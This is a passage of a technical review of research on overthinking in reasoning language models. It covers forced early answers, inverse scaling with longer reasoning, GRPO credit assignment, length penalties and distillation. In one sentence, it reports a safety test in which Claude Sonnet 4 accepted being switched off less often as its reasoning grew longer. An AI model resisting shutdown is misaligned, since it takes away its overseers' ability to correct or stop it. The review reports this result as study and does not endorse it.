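Zhou and colleagues forced answers at different intervals in the same 240 traces and counted the traces that were right early but wrong at the end. They found 5 when they cut every 1,024 tokens, 5 at every 512 and 7 at every 256. Adding cuts can't lower this count, and the two extra traces had seemed never to be right when cut less often. Caldarella and colleagues cut at every line break, or about 370 times in the average Qwen3 trace on AIME, so their rates aren't comparable with rates from less frequent cuts.

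Requiring the same right answer at two consecutive cuts, 512 tokens apart, reduced the rate from 2.7% to 2.2% for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and from 3.4% to 1.1% for the 7-billion-parameter version. The counts are tiny (9 traces fell to 3 for the larger model), but they suggest that a fair share of the early right answers did not last until the next cut.

Chance can also affect the final answer. Zhou and colleagues took 12 traces in which the smaller model was right early but wrong at the end, went back to the first correct cut in each, and generated eight new continuations from it. Half of the 96 continuations ended correctly, compared with 98% for matched traces that had originally ended correctly. For two of the 12 traces, all eight continuations ended correctly, and for another two, none did. This suggests that some prefixes do tend to lead the model away from a right answer, while other traces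 probably failed by chance. When the researchers chose starting points without looking at how the traces ended, continuing past a right answer lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points on average.

Another approach is to accept a new answer only after it has lasted for a set number of sentences. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forcing an answer after every sentence from three Qwen3 models. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, they found about three brief flips per trace, in which the answer changed and then returned to its previous value within a few sentences. If a model moves from C to B and back to C, and B is correct, Caldarella and colleagues would record harmful overthinking, but Datta and colleagues would ignore B if it didn't last long enough.

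For multiple-choice questions, researchers can avoid sampling noise by reading the model's probability for each option instead of generating one answer, as *Reasoning Theater* does with four options. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) treats the model as having no answer until a confidence score passes a threshold. This prevents a weak preference from counting as an answer, but the results then depend on the threshold.

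### How early the answer appears

Estimates of when the answer appears vary greatly between tasks. Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed at some point in only 32% of cases, and that the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its last change. But their average includes tasks that only require choosing a tool, where the answer almost never changed. On multiple-choice questions, it stayed the same about half the time. These figures measure how soon the model settles on an answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

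*Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) measures how early the right answer first appears by dividing the number of that step by the total number of steps. For every model tested, more than half of the samples contain many ineffective steps, and Qwen3-8B does little better than a much smaller R1-Distill model.

By contrast, *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that fewer than 4% of the answers a model eventually got right were available after the first reasoning step, and that accuracy then rose gradually. In that experiment, most of the reasoning evidently helped the model reach correct answers.

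*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measures how much of a correct response comes after the first point at which a program could extract the right answer. The median was 92.2% on CogniLoad, a set of generated logic puzzles, and zero on GSM8K and two other reasoning benchmarks. This method doesn't force an answer, so it only detects answers that the model has already written down. A model might have been able to answer a GSM8K question much earlier if someone had stopped it and asked.

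## Whether longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Continued reasoning can lead a model to abandon a right answer or correct a wrong one. Longer reasoning lowers overall accuracy only if models abandon right answers more often than they correct wrong ones. Several studies conclude that this happens, at least past a certain length, but some of the evidence is much weaker than it looks.

### Long traces and hard problems

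Longer reasoning traces are usually less accurate. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that accuracy drops sharply with length across 960 traces generated by Nemotron-4B, a small NVIDIA model, for the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The paper interprets this as confirmation that the extra computation in longer traces is largely unproductive.

*Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) summarises earlier work in which shorter answers were more accurate on average, although accuracy initially rose when models reasoned for longer. Hard problems lead to both longer traces and more mistakes, so shorter answers could be more accurate on average even if extra reasoning always helped. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, researchers have to vary the length of reasoning on the same problems.

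### Budget forcing

Budget forcing, a technique from *s1* (2025), controls how long a model thinks. The software adds the word "Wait" whenever the model tries to stop before a set number of thinking tokens, and it ends the thinking when the model reaches that number. In the *s1* experiments, the gains from longer thinking eventually flattened out.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, looked for a point beyond which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. They tested two 32-billion-parameter models, R1-32B and s1-32B, at 32 budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. In the main test, each model answered all 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 at every budget. Some of the accuracies they report follow.

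| Thinking tokens | 500 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-32B | 28.2% | 37.8% | 46.5% | 50.2% | 53.8% | 55.8% | 54.9% |
| s1-32B | 24.8% | 33.2% | 41.8% | 44.5% | 47.1% | 47.6% | 45.8% |

Both models did best at 12,000 tokens and slightly worse at 16,000. Zhou, Ling and colleagues also counted how often an answer changed from wrong to right (a positive flip) or from right to wrong (a negative flip) between one budget and the next. They report that negative flips outnumber positive ones from about 7,000 tokens for R1-32B. On MATH500, this starts at about 2,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 8,000 for the hardest.

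They read 80 of the negative flips and judged that in 67.5% of them the model had explicitly reconsidered and rejected a right answer. Another 20% came from mistakes in carrying out a different method, and the rest from repetitive or unfocused text.

### Figures that do not add up

The reported accuracies do not fit the experiment as described. The models answered each of the 60 problems once per budget, so accuracy can only change in steps of 1.67 points. Thirty-three correct answers give 55.0% and thirty-four give 56.7%, but the reported figures are 55.8% and 54.9%. None of the 14 percentages in the table matches a whole number of problems. Averaging several runs could produce such figures, but Zhou, Ling and colleagues describe no repeated runs, and they chose greedy decoding to make the outputs deterministic.

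The reported decline of 0.9 points for R1-32B is about half a problem out of 60. The paper's 95% confidence interval, 0.4 to 1.4 points, is far too narrow for so few problems. If one problem had gone from right to wrong and nothing else had changed, resampling the problems would give an interval of 0 to 5 points.

The flip counts can't be right as described. Each row of the table is described as counting all flips from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens, so the counts should shrink as the starting budget rises. Instead, negative flips increase from 31 at 1,000 tokens to 83 at 16,000, where the count should be zero. The table's 24 positive and 79 negative flips from 12,000 tokens onwards would mean a net loss of 55 right answers, but R1-32B had only about 33 to lose, and its reported accuracy fell by less than one point.

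The 7,000-token crossover has the same difficulty. R1-32B's accuracy kept rising until 12,000 tokens, so it was still gaining more right answers than it lost. Positive flips minus negative flips over any interval equals the change in the number of right answers, so flips and accuracy have to agree, although Zhou, Ling and colleagues suggest that flips are the more sensitive measure.

The April 2026 preprint and the version published at ACL in July contain the same accuracies and flip counts. The GPQA results look somewhat better, although four of the seven percentages don't match a whole number of questions either. R1-32B's accuracy on GPQA peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000, a difference of about five questions out of 198.

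Budget forcing could also lower accuracy itself, since the word "Wait" prompts a model to reconsider an answer it was about to give. To check this, Zhou, Ling and colleagues let R1-32B stop on its own on 560 problems from AIME and MATH500. Its accuracy was 71.9% for traces under 4,000 tokens and 44.7% for those over 12,000. But the problems differed by trace length, so their difficulty could explain the drop.

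The results of this check are also implausibly low. They total 309 correct answers, so accuracy on MATH500 was at most 62%, even if the model got every AIME problem wrong. The six models in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, including a 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, averaged 94.6%. It's reasonable to believe that gains flatten out at high budgets, because *s1* shows this too, but these figures are not good evidence that accuracy then falls.

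### Tasks that punish longer reasoning

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that longer reasoning can lower accuracy. Inverse scaling means that performance gets worse as a resource increases, here the number of reasoning tokens. The researchers tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen, and varied the length of reasoning in two ways.

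In the controlled setup, they asked for more or less reasoning, using either phrases such as "think harder" with a token budget or the built-in effort levels of OpenAI's models. In the natural setup, they collected five responses to each question without mentioning length. They ranked each question's responses from shortest to longest, then compared accuracy across all the questions at each rank. Both setups compare the same questions at each length, so easy questions dropping out can't explain a decline in accuracy.

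| Task | What the model has to do | Results with longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading Math | Count two objects despite irrelevant probabilities in the prompt | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 70% to 30% in the natural setup |
| Misleading Python | Count two objects despite irrelevant code in the prompt | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to about 80% in the controlled setup, while o3 improved |
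| Famous paradoxes | Answer a trivial question worded like a well-known puzzle | Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 got worse |
| Student grades | Predict a grade from habits such as study, sleep and stress | Claude Opus 4 got worse in the controlled setup without examples, but results varied between models |
| Zebra puzzles | Solve a logic grid from a list of clues | All models got worse in the natural setup, with mixed results in the controlled one |

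In a counting question, the model might be told that it has an apple and an orange, given several irrelevant statements about probability, and then asked how many fruits it has. The answer is always 2. In the traces that Gema and colleagues read, models were distracted by the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, and then returned to those details. The models seemed to be trying to use everything in the prompt, which is sensible on most questions.

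In the grades task, study hours were the best predictor of a student's real grade, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. Including 8 or 16 students with known grades in the prompt largely corrected this, so the harm depended on how little information the model had.

The natural setup leaves some doubt about whether long reasoning causes mistakes or results from them. A model that makes an early mistake on a logic puzzle may run into contradictions and write a long trace trying to resolve them. Gema and colleagues found excessive hypothesis testing and self-doubt in the longest traces on the zebra puzzles, which fits either explanation. When they instead requested different amounts of reasoning, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on these puzzles rose, fell and then recovered.

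The controlled results on the counting tasks are therefore the most convincing, because the researchers changed the amount of reasoning themselves. But telling a model to think harder could also lead it to treat the question as difficult, so the effect may not come from length alone.

Gema and colleagues also built these tasks to expose failures. Models stayed highly accurate with longer reasoning on ordinary arithmetic sets, including GSM8K and ASDiv. The study shows that extra reasoning can make a capable model worse at a trivial task, but not how often this happens in normal use.

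Longer reasoning also changed some answers on safety tests. Gema and colleagues asked models how they felt about being switched off. With more reasoning, the share of answers that accepted it fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for o3. Most of the other safety tests showed little or no clear trend.

### Traces that finish early

Another common method is to plot the accuracy of forced answers from the traces still running at each length. These curves often fall at long lengths. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin argue that this happens because traces on easy problems tend to finish early with the right answer, so the ones still running are increasingly from hard problems.

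In the following invented example, ten traces are still running at 2,000 tokens.

| Traces | Number | Right at 2,000 tokens | Right at 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish before 3,000 tokens | 5 | 5 | No longer counted |
| Still running at 3,000 tokens | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| All traces running at the time | 10, then 5 | 7 of 10 (70%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

Accuracy among the running traces falls by 10 points, although no answer got worse and one improved. Zhou, Rong and Lin split such a change into two terms:

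$$M(T')-M(T)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[A(T')-A(T)\mid\tau\ge T']}_{\text{within-trace change}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[A(T)\mid\tau\ge T']-\mathbb{E}[A(T)\mid\tau\ge T]}_{\text{composition change}}$$

$M(T)$ is the accuracy of the traces still running at $T$ tokens, $A(T)$ is 1 if a trace's forced answer at $T$ tokens is correct and 0 otherwise, and $\tau$ is the length at which the trace ends. Only the within-trace change measures how further reasoning affected the answers. It follows the five surviving traces, whose accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, a gain of 20 points. The composition change compares the accuracy of those five at the earlier point (40%) with that of all ten traces at the same point (70%), a loss of 30 points.

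Zhou, Rong and Lin applied this to six models with up to 8 billion parameters, mostly on the harder MATH500 problems. They forced an answer every 512 tokens, calculated both terms for each interval from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, and added them up. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy of running traces | Within-trace change | Composition change |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
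| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens | −28.6 | +7.9 | −36.5 |

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy among the traces still running fell from about 57% to 48%, even though the traces that continued improved by 8.5 points. Wherever accuracy fell, the cause was a change in which traces were still running.

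The evidence is weaker at greater lengths. In the last row, the 95% confidence interval for the within-trace change runs from −4.4 to +21.8 points, so reasoning beyond 4,096 tokens could have raised accuracy considerably or lowered it somewhat. The smaller model had also stopped improving by the last interval before 4,096 tokens, where the within-trace change was −0.7 points.

Sorting complete traces by length causes a similar distortion. The same model's accuracy fell by 9.1 points for every additional 512 tokens, but many of the longest traces had hit the token limit. Among traces that ended on their own, accuracy fell by only 2.4 points.

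This objection applies to Zhou, Ling and colleagues' check on natural lengths and probably to the curve in *Know When to Stop*. It doesn't apply to the main results from budget forcing, where all 60 problems remain at every budget, or to those of Gema and colleagues.

### Commitment and verdict

The within-trace change is a net figure, so many corrections could hide some cases where the model abandons a right answer for a wrong one. To look at these losses directly, Zhou, Rong and Lin compare the commitment, which is the probability that the model's answer is right if it stops now, with the verdict, which is the probability that its final answer will be right if it continues. Stopping improves accuracy when the commitment is higher.

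Suppose two traces both have a verdict of 50%, but one has a commitment of 75% and the other 25%. Stopping raises expected accuracy by 25 percentage points in the first case and lowers it by 25 in the second. A tool that only predicts whether a model will finish with the right answer can't distinguish the two cases.

Tracking that prediction over time doesn't help either. Suppose a model has the right answer now but will lose it in 40% of continuations. Its commitment is 100%, and its verdict is already 60%. After the next step, an accurate verdict may rise or fall, but it will average 60% because the expected loss was already included. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. A steady verdict is therefore not evidence that further reasoning is harmless.

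The gap between the two probabilities is what reveals the harm:

$$V_t-C_t=\mathbb{E}_t\left[d_{t+1}+d_{t+2}+\dots+d_n\right]$$

Here $C_t$ is the commitment after step $t$, $V_t$ is the verdict, $d_s$ is the change in commitment at step $s$, and $n$ is the last step of the trace. $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over possible continuations of what the model has written so far. In the example, the remaining changes together lower the commitment by 40 points on average, from 100% to 60%. The comparison covers only accuracy, so saving tokens can justify stopping even when the verdict is higher than the commitment.

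### How often a right answer is lost

To estimate this gap, Zhou, Rong and Lin took every trace in which R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gave a correct forced answer within 2,048 tokens, whatever happened later in the trace. They generated four new continuations from the first checkpoint with a correct answer in each trace, which gave them 379 starting points.

The continuations ended with the right answer 96.4% of the time. The immediate answer was right at every starting point, so continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.2 to 5.2. All four continuations ended with the right answer at 348 of the 379 starting points, and at least two ended with a wrong answer at 13.

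Nearly half of the losses came from just twelve starting points, 3% of the total. These were taken from the traces, described earlier, that were right early but wrong at the end, and the model lost the right answer again in about half of the new continuations from them. In a separate test with eight new traces for each of 367 problems, ten problems produced 40% of the traces that were right early and wrong at the end. Evidently, there are some problems on which this model repeatedly reaches the right answer and then abandons it.

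The earlier experiment with a planted wrong answer shows how often a model's intermediate answer can differ from its final one. Answers forced immediately after the planted sentence repeated the wrong answer in 64.4% of cases, but only 5.0% of full continuations ended with it. Stopping right after the planted sentence would have lowered accuracy by about 61 points.

A vaguer interruption, which claimed a mistake without proposing another answer, had little effect on either probability. These models can recover from an unsupported claim, but a wrong argument that a model has generated itself may be harder to reject because it comes with apparent reasons.

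Zhou, Rong and Lin also calculated the most that early stopping could raise accuracy. Oracle stopping, which requires knowing the right answer, raised it from 77.3% to 79.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 77.5% to 80.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model. These gains are two traces out of 110 and two out of 80, and both confidence intervals extend to zero.

Their larger samples suggest slightly more room for improvement. The answer was right at some checkpoint but wrong at the end in 13 of 367 traces for the smaller model and 9 of 262 for the larger one. That share, about 3.5% for both, equals the oracle's gain. The saving in tokens was much larger, at 39%.

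### Why the estimates differ

Where the studies use similar problems, their estimates of the loss are similar, at a few points. In the truncation experiments by Guan and colleagues, accuracy on MATH500 at the end of a trace was 1.83 points below its peak on average. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which both groups tested, the loss was 2.82 points, close to the oracle gain of 2.5. These two figures are close partly by luck, because the methods differ. One takes the best of many cuts, with sixteen answers at each, while the other uses one answer every 512 tokens and only the harder problems.

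Guan and colleagues found much larger losses for the same model on other benchmarks: 9.76 points on AIME, 15.37 on LiveCodeBench and 25.64 on GPQA. Lucky guesses can explain some of the loss on GPQA but little of the loss on LiveCodeBench. Zhou, Rong and Lin tested only mathematics, so their results don't contradict these figures. Fresh continuations on GPQA would help show how much of the loss on that benchmark is real.

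On AIME 2024, 88% of the smaller model's 120 traces reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, and only 12 gave a right answer early. None of those 12 ended with a wrong answer, but with so few traces, the true rate at which early right answers become wrong could still be as high as about 25%.

Another part of the disagreement comes from how the studies count overthinking. Caldarella and colleagues cut the reasoning at several hundred points and need only one cut to give the right answer. They found harmful overthinking in a third of answers to AIME 2025, while Guan and colleagues found an average loss of 4.88 points on AIME. The two studies also tested different models.

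Caldarella and colleagues also report that, once a model has reached the right answer, the probability that it is still correct falls to about 0.2 after roughly 100 more steps. In their image experiments, however, most traces that reached a right answer also ended with one, and most models averaged fewer than 50 steps in total. The 0.2 figure therefore probably describes a small group of unusually long traces, which would make it another case where traces on easy questions have ended and those on hard questions remain.

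Gema and colleagues' results are compatible with a small loss on MATH500, because ordinary mathematics problems contain few irrelevant details to pursue. Longer reasoning seems most likely to lower accuracy when the obvious answer is right and the prompt offers plausible reasons to doubt it. The size of the effect in current commercial models is harder to estimate, because Gema and colleagues tested large models from 2025 on tasks designed to mislead them, and the fresh continuations all come from a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

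## How training rewards extra reasoning

Reinforcement learning usually scores a whole response by its final answer, so checks written after a correct answer receive the same credit as the reasoning that produced it. This could explain why reasoning models check so much, although shared credit encourages checking only under certain conditions. Other features of training can also make responses longer.

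### How GRPO assigns credit

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1, compares the rewards of a group of $G$ responses to the same question, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The advantage of response $i$ is the distance of its reward $r_i$ from the group's average, in standard deviations:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

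Training then makes every token more likely in responses with a positive advantage and less likely in those with a negative one. The original GRPO also divides the advantage by the length of the response, so each token in a long response has less weight.

Here is an invented group of four attempts at one question. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5.

| Attempt | What happens | Tokens | Reward | Advantage | Weight per token |
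|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reaches the right answer and stops | 300 | 1 | +1 | +1/300 |
| 2 | Reaches the right answer after 300 tokens, then checks it for 600 | 900 | 1 | +1 | +1/900 |
| 3 | Reaches a wrong answer and stops | 300 | 0 | −1 | −1/300 |
| 4 | Tries several methods and finishes with a wrong answer | 900 | 0 | −1 | −1/900 |

The last 600 tokens of attempt 2 are checks that didn't change its answer, but each has the same positive weight as a token in the first 300. The checks therefore receive two-thirds of that response's credit.

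Shared credit makes the model check more in future only if successful attempts contain more checking than unsuccessful ones. If attempt 4 had used 600 tokens to check a wrong answer, training would have discouraged that checking about as strongly as it encouraged the checking in attempt 2. When every attempt is right, as on a question like 2+3, all the advantages are zero, so training on that question neither encourages nor discourages extra checks.

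### Checking during a training run

Wei, Shi and colleagues looked for this difference between successful and unsuccessful attempts in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers and proper formatting. In each attempt, they found the first sentence after which a program could extract the right answer, then counted words associated with checking before and after that sentence.

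Both counts rose during training, as did accuracy. For the same question, successful attempts also repeated their final answers more often than unsuccessful ones. In one example, the model must calculate how many minutes a walk takes. Early in training, it fails to convert 3 hours and 24 minutes into minutes. Later it correctly answers 204, and later still it answers 204, adds a verification step and gives 204 again.

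These observations fit the explanation but don't establish it. Word counts rise as responses get longer, even if the share of text devoted to checking stays the same. In the comparison of repeated answers, an attempt that changes its answer several times may not reach its final one until near the end, which leaves little room to repeat it. If unsuccessful attempts change their answers more often, they could have fewer repeats despite just as much checking.

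Keywords are also an unreliable sign of checking. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, left "wait" and "try again" off their list because these phrases produced so many false positives. Even their stricter list matched "check again" in a response that only tried one value after another.

They also found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero (a version of R1 trained with reinforcement learning alone), already wrote such phrases before that training. One response included "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Reinforcement learning can therefore amplify an existing behavior rather than create it.

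Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They collected 20 non-thinking responses from Qwen3-8B to each of 256 questions and applied one GRPO update. They then measured the change in the model's internal activity on a scale where 0 is the original model's non-thinking mode and 1 is its thinking mode.

The update moved the model by +0.0075 towards thinking mode. With the advantages randomly reassigned within each group, the model moved by −0.0022, and with every response rewarded equally, it moved by +0.0006. The responses were the same each time, so the shift came from which ones received credit. Right responses resembled thinking mode only 3 percentile points more than wrong ones on average, but a full training run of 67 steps moved the model by 0.56.

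This is good evidence that rewarding right answers can by itself encourage a model to reason longer, but not that the added reasoning is unnecessary. Much of it was evidently useful, since accuracy on AIME problems rose from 17% to 43% in the full run.

### Editing out the later reasoning

Wei and colleagues also changed the credit that surplus reasoning receives. Their method, Dynamic Rollout Editing (DRE), finds where each attempt can be safely cut. Starting from the first sentence that contains the right answer, they insert "Final Answer" after each sentence in turn and let the model finish. They delete all reasoning after the first point where the model gives the same right answer and ends its thinking, then have it write its visible answer again.

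Each group contains four original attempts and a counterpart for each, which is an edited version if the edit succeeded and an unchanged copy if it didn't. A successful edit scores 1, a correct but unedited attempt scores 0, and a wrong attempt scores −1. A shortened version of attempt 2 would therefore score higher than the full version.

The lower score would also discourage the first 300 tokens of attempt 2, which found the answer. To prevent this, Wei and colleagues leave those tokens of the original out of the update. When they removed this protection in a test, reasoning before the first right answer shrank the most and accuracy later fell, which suggests that penalising a whole response for its extra reasoning can damage the useful part.

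They compared DRE with plain GRPO and with GRPO plus a length penalty on three models that could already reason at length. The table gives the average number of thinking tokens and the average accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, LiveCodeBench and three years of AIME.

| Model | Original | GRPO | GRPO with length penalty | DRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 17,407 (71.8%) | 16,739 (71.5%) | 17,051 (70.5%) | 12,545 (72.3%) |
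| Qwen3-8B | 13,609 (63.6%) | 13,365 (63.2%) | 13,030 (62.6%) | 10,572 (63.9%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 14,572 (80.8%) | 13,238 (78.7%) | 13,710 (79.1%) | 10,979 (79.8%) |

DRE reduced thinking by 22% to 28% and left average accuracy within a point of the original. On a selection of AIME 2024 samples, most of the reduction was in the thinking after the first correct answer. The reduction was smaller on programming problems, at 8% to 17%, perhaps because all the training problems were mathematical.

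The comparison with the other methods is somewhat unfair. Wei and colleagues stopped DRE training once the model's full traces were shorter, on average, than the original model's reasoning up to its first correct answer. For plain GRPO and the length penalty, they used the model after 100 steps, however long its traces were.

These results show that developers can train away much of the surplus, but they don't show that GRPO caused it. Plain GRPO shortened all three models' thinking by 2% to 9%. Shared credit may already have had most of its effect during the models' extensive earlier training, or its effect may be weaker than the run on Qwen3-4B-Base suggests.

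### The length bias in GRPO

Dividing by response length introduces a separate bias. In the four-attempt example, each token in the short wrong attempt receives three times the penalty of a token in the long one, so training discourages long wrong answers less strongly per token. When the answers are right, training favors the short attempt, because each of its tokens gets three times as much credit.

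Liu and colleagues identified this bias and proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It divides by a constant instead of each response's length. It also removes division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions that almost all attempts get right or almost all get wrong.

Qwen2.5-1.5B's responses grew longer during training with both methods. Under GRPO, they kept growing after the reward had nearly stopped improving, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong responses much shorter. The length division also appeared in all five open-source implementations examined of PPO, an older method whose formula doesn't include it. The bias could therefore affect models whose developers never used GRPO.

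Dr. GRPO makes two changes at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of length. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, kept the standard deviation term and compared only the two ways of averaging over tokens. GRPO divides by the length of each response, while a variant called DAPO divides by the total length of all responses in the group.

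With the GRPO version, Qwen3-1.7B-Base's wrong responses became much longer than its correct ones, and training was unstable. For R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, training was stable with both versions. Its responses to any one question varied less in length, so dividing by length made less difference.

DAPO's averaging removes the bias within a group by weighting every token in it equally. But each token in a group of long responses still gets less weight than each token in a group of short ones. An updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists seven more methods without length normalization, including OREAL, PKPO and Seed-GRPO.

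The bias is a poor explanation for repeated checking of right answers, because it favours shorter responses when the answer is right. Liu and colleagues' own measurements of DeepSeek's models support this. Between DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero, the average length of right responses rose from 621 to 4,965 characters, and the average length of wrong responses rose from 1,039 to 8,206. Both grew about eightfold, although the bias should have lengthened wrong responses more. Some of the growth in right responses probably comes from harder questions that only R1-Zero could answer.

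Responses can also grow without the bias. Zhu and colleagues averaged over tokens instead of responses in their full training run, and Qwen3-8B's responses still grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. Correcting the normalization therefore removes one source of excess length, mainly in wrong answers, but training still gives credit for unnecessary checks.

### Length penalties

A simpler remedy is to subtract something from the reward for length. Nohara and colleagues tested several such methods, including the Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP), which sets the reward to

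$$R=c-\beta\cdot\text{length}\cdot\max\left(a,\frac{1}{G}\right)$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $a$ is the share of correct attempts at the question, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty per token is therefore highest on easy questions.

Even a small length penalty can have a large effect when every attempt at a question is correct. Suppose two correct attempts take 300 tokens, two take 900, and the penalty per token, $\beta$, is 0.0001. The short attempts earn a reward of 0.97 and the long ones 0.91. Without the penalty, all four advantages would be zero, and the model would have no incentive to stop sooner on that question. With it, subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.03 gives the short attempts an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1.

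Nohara and colleagues trained three small models with length penalties of different strengths and otherwise matched settings. Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate response length. On AIME 2024, for example, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens under the best setting of the ALP penalty, and 19.5% with more than 12,000 tokens when training rewarded only accuracy. The gain is probably a little overstated because they identified the best setting from the test results.

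The best length also depends on the problem and on how people use the model. On AIME 2025, the hardest mathematics test in the study, two of the three models kept improving as their responses got longer. Even where single responses became less accurate with length, the most common answer among many responses to the same problem usually became more accurate. Longer reasoning made the model's typical answer better but its individual answers more varied. A length penalty could therefore help users who take a single response but hurt those who take a majority vote.

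How much training shortens reasoning depends heavily on the method. The length penalty in Wei and colleagues' comparison saved only 2% to 6% of thinking tokens and lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 1.6 points, whereas AdaptThink cut thinking on easy questions by more than 80% in tests by Aggarwal and colleagues. When Nohara and colleagues trained on only the shortest 8 of every 16 responses, a method called GFPO, responses grew longer than they did without it. They suspect that leaving out long wrong responses prevented the model from learning to avoid them.

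### Credit for separate parts of a trace

A length penalty applies equally to useful and useless tokens. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues tried to distinguish them by giving different parts of a trace different credit.

They first looked for signs of unproductive reasoning in Nemotron-4B's 960 traces on AIME 2024. They sorted the traces into five groups by length and compared right and wrong ones within each group. The clearest difference was in recomputation, which they measured by counting numbers that recur at least three times in calculations. In the shortest group, wrong traces had 14.6 instances per 100 words and right ones had 4.9. The difference held in every group except the longest.

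Self-contradicting phrases such as "can't be right" were moderately more common in wrong traces. Hedging words such as "wait" and "hmm", which people most readily associate with overthinking, appeared about 0.5 times per 100 words in both right and wrong traces.

Matching traces by length doesn't control for difficulty. A problem that requires working through many similar cases could produce both more repeated numbers and more mistakes, so recomputation is a sign of a wrong trace but not necessarily a cause of the error.

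Lee and colleagues' training method, DASH, divides a reasoning trace at each answer the model states along the way. It rewards segments that lead to a right answer and penalises those that lead to a wrong one. If a model finds the right answer and then abandons it, DASH can therefore encourage the first part of the trace and discourage the second. It also gives a smaller reward each time the model reconfirms a right answer.

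Adding DASH to Dr. GRPO raised Nemotron-4B's average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 58.1% to 59.5%. The model abandoned approaches 1.07 times per trace instead of 1.80, and its hedging fell by 14%. Contradictions rose by 13%, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the model noticing and fixing more of its mistakes. But accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 50.3% to 47.5%, even though the paper's conclusion describes DASH as the most accurate method on that test.

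Average length barely changed (+0.03%). This makes sense because DASH still gives some credit for confirming a right answer again, and Lee and colleagues had turned off its explicit length penalty in this version. The model wrote fewer self-doubt phrases but used about as many tokens, so a fall in such phrases is poor evidence of less overthinking.

### Copying long traces

Distillation could also pass on unnecessary checks. CoTJudger reports similar redundancy ratios for R1-Distill-Llama-70B and its teacher, DeepSeek-R1. This fits the explanation but doesn't show that the student learned these checks from the teacher's traces.

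In *First Try Matters*, the work on reflection that Hu and colleagues describe, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test. They collected traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times, and made six training sets by cutting the traces after the first proposed answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. The model that had written each trace then completed it so that the text didn't end abruptly. Each training set had 28 million tokens, so the set with the shortest traces covered 6,754 questions and the set with the longest covered 3,405.

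Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both wrote longer responses after training on reasoning traces with more reflection. The researchers controlled how much reflection the traces contained, so this is strong evidence that distillation can pass long reasoning on to the student model.

Accuracy also rose by 4.05 points from the shortest training traces to the longest, and better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points. Kang and colleagues suspect that the extra reflection showed the students more ways to solve each problem. If so, a developer who removes every redundant check from the training traces could get a model that reasons more briefly but less accurately.

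Distillation can't be the whole explanation, because models trained with reinforcement learning show the same pattern. Kang and colleagues also analysed eight existing reasoning models, four distilled and four trained with reinforcement learning. In all eight, over 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

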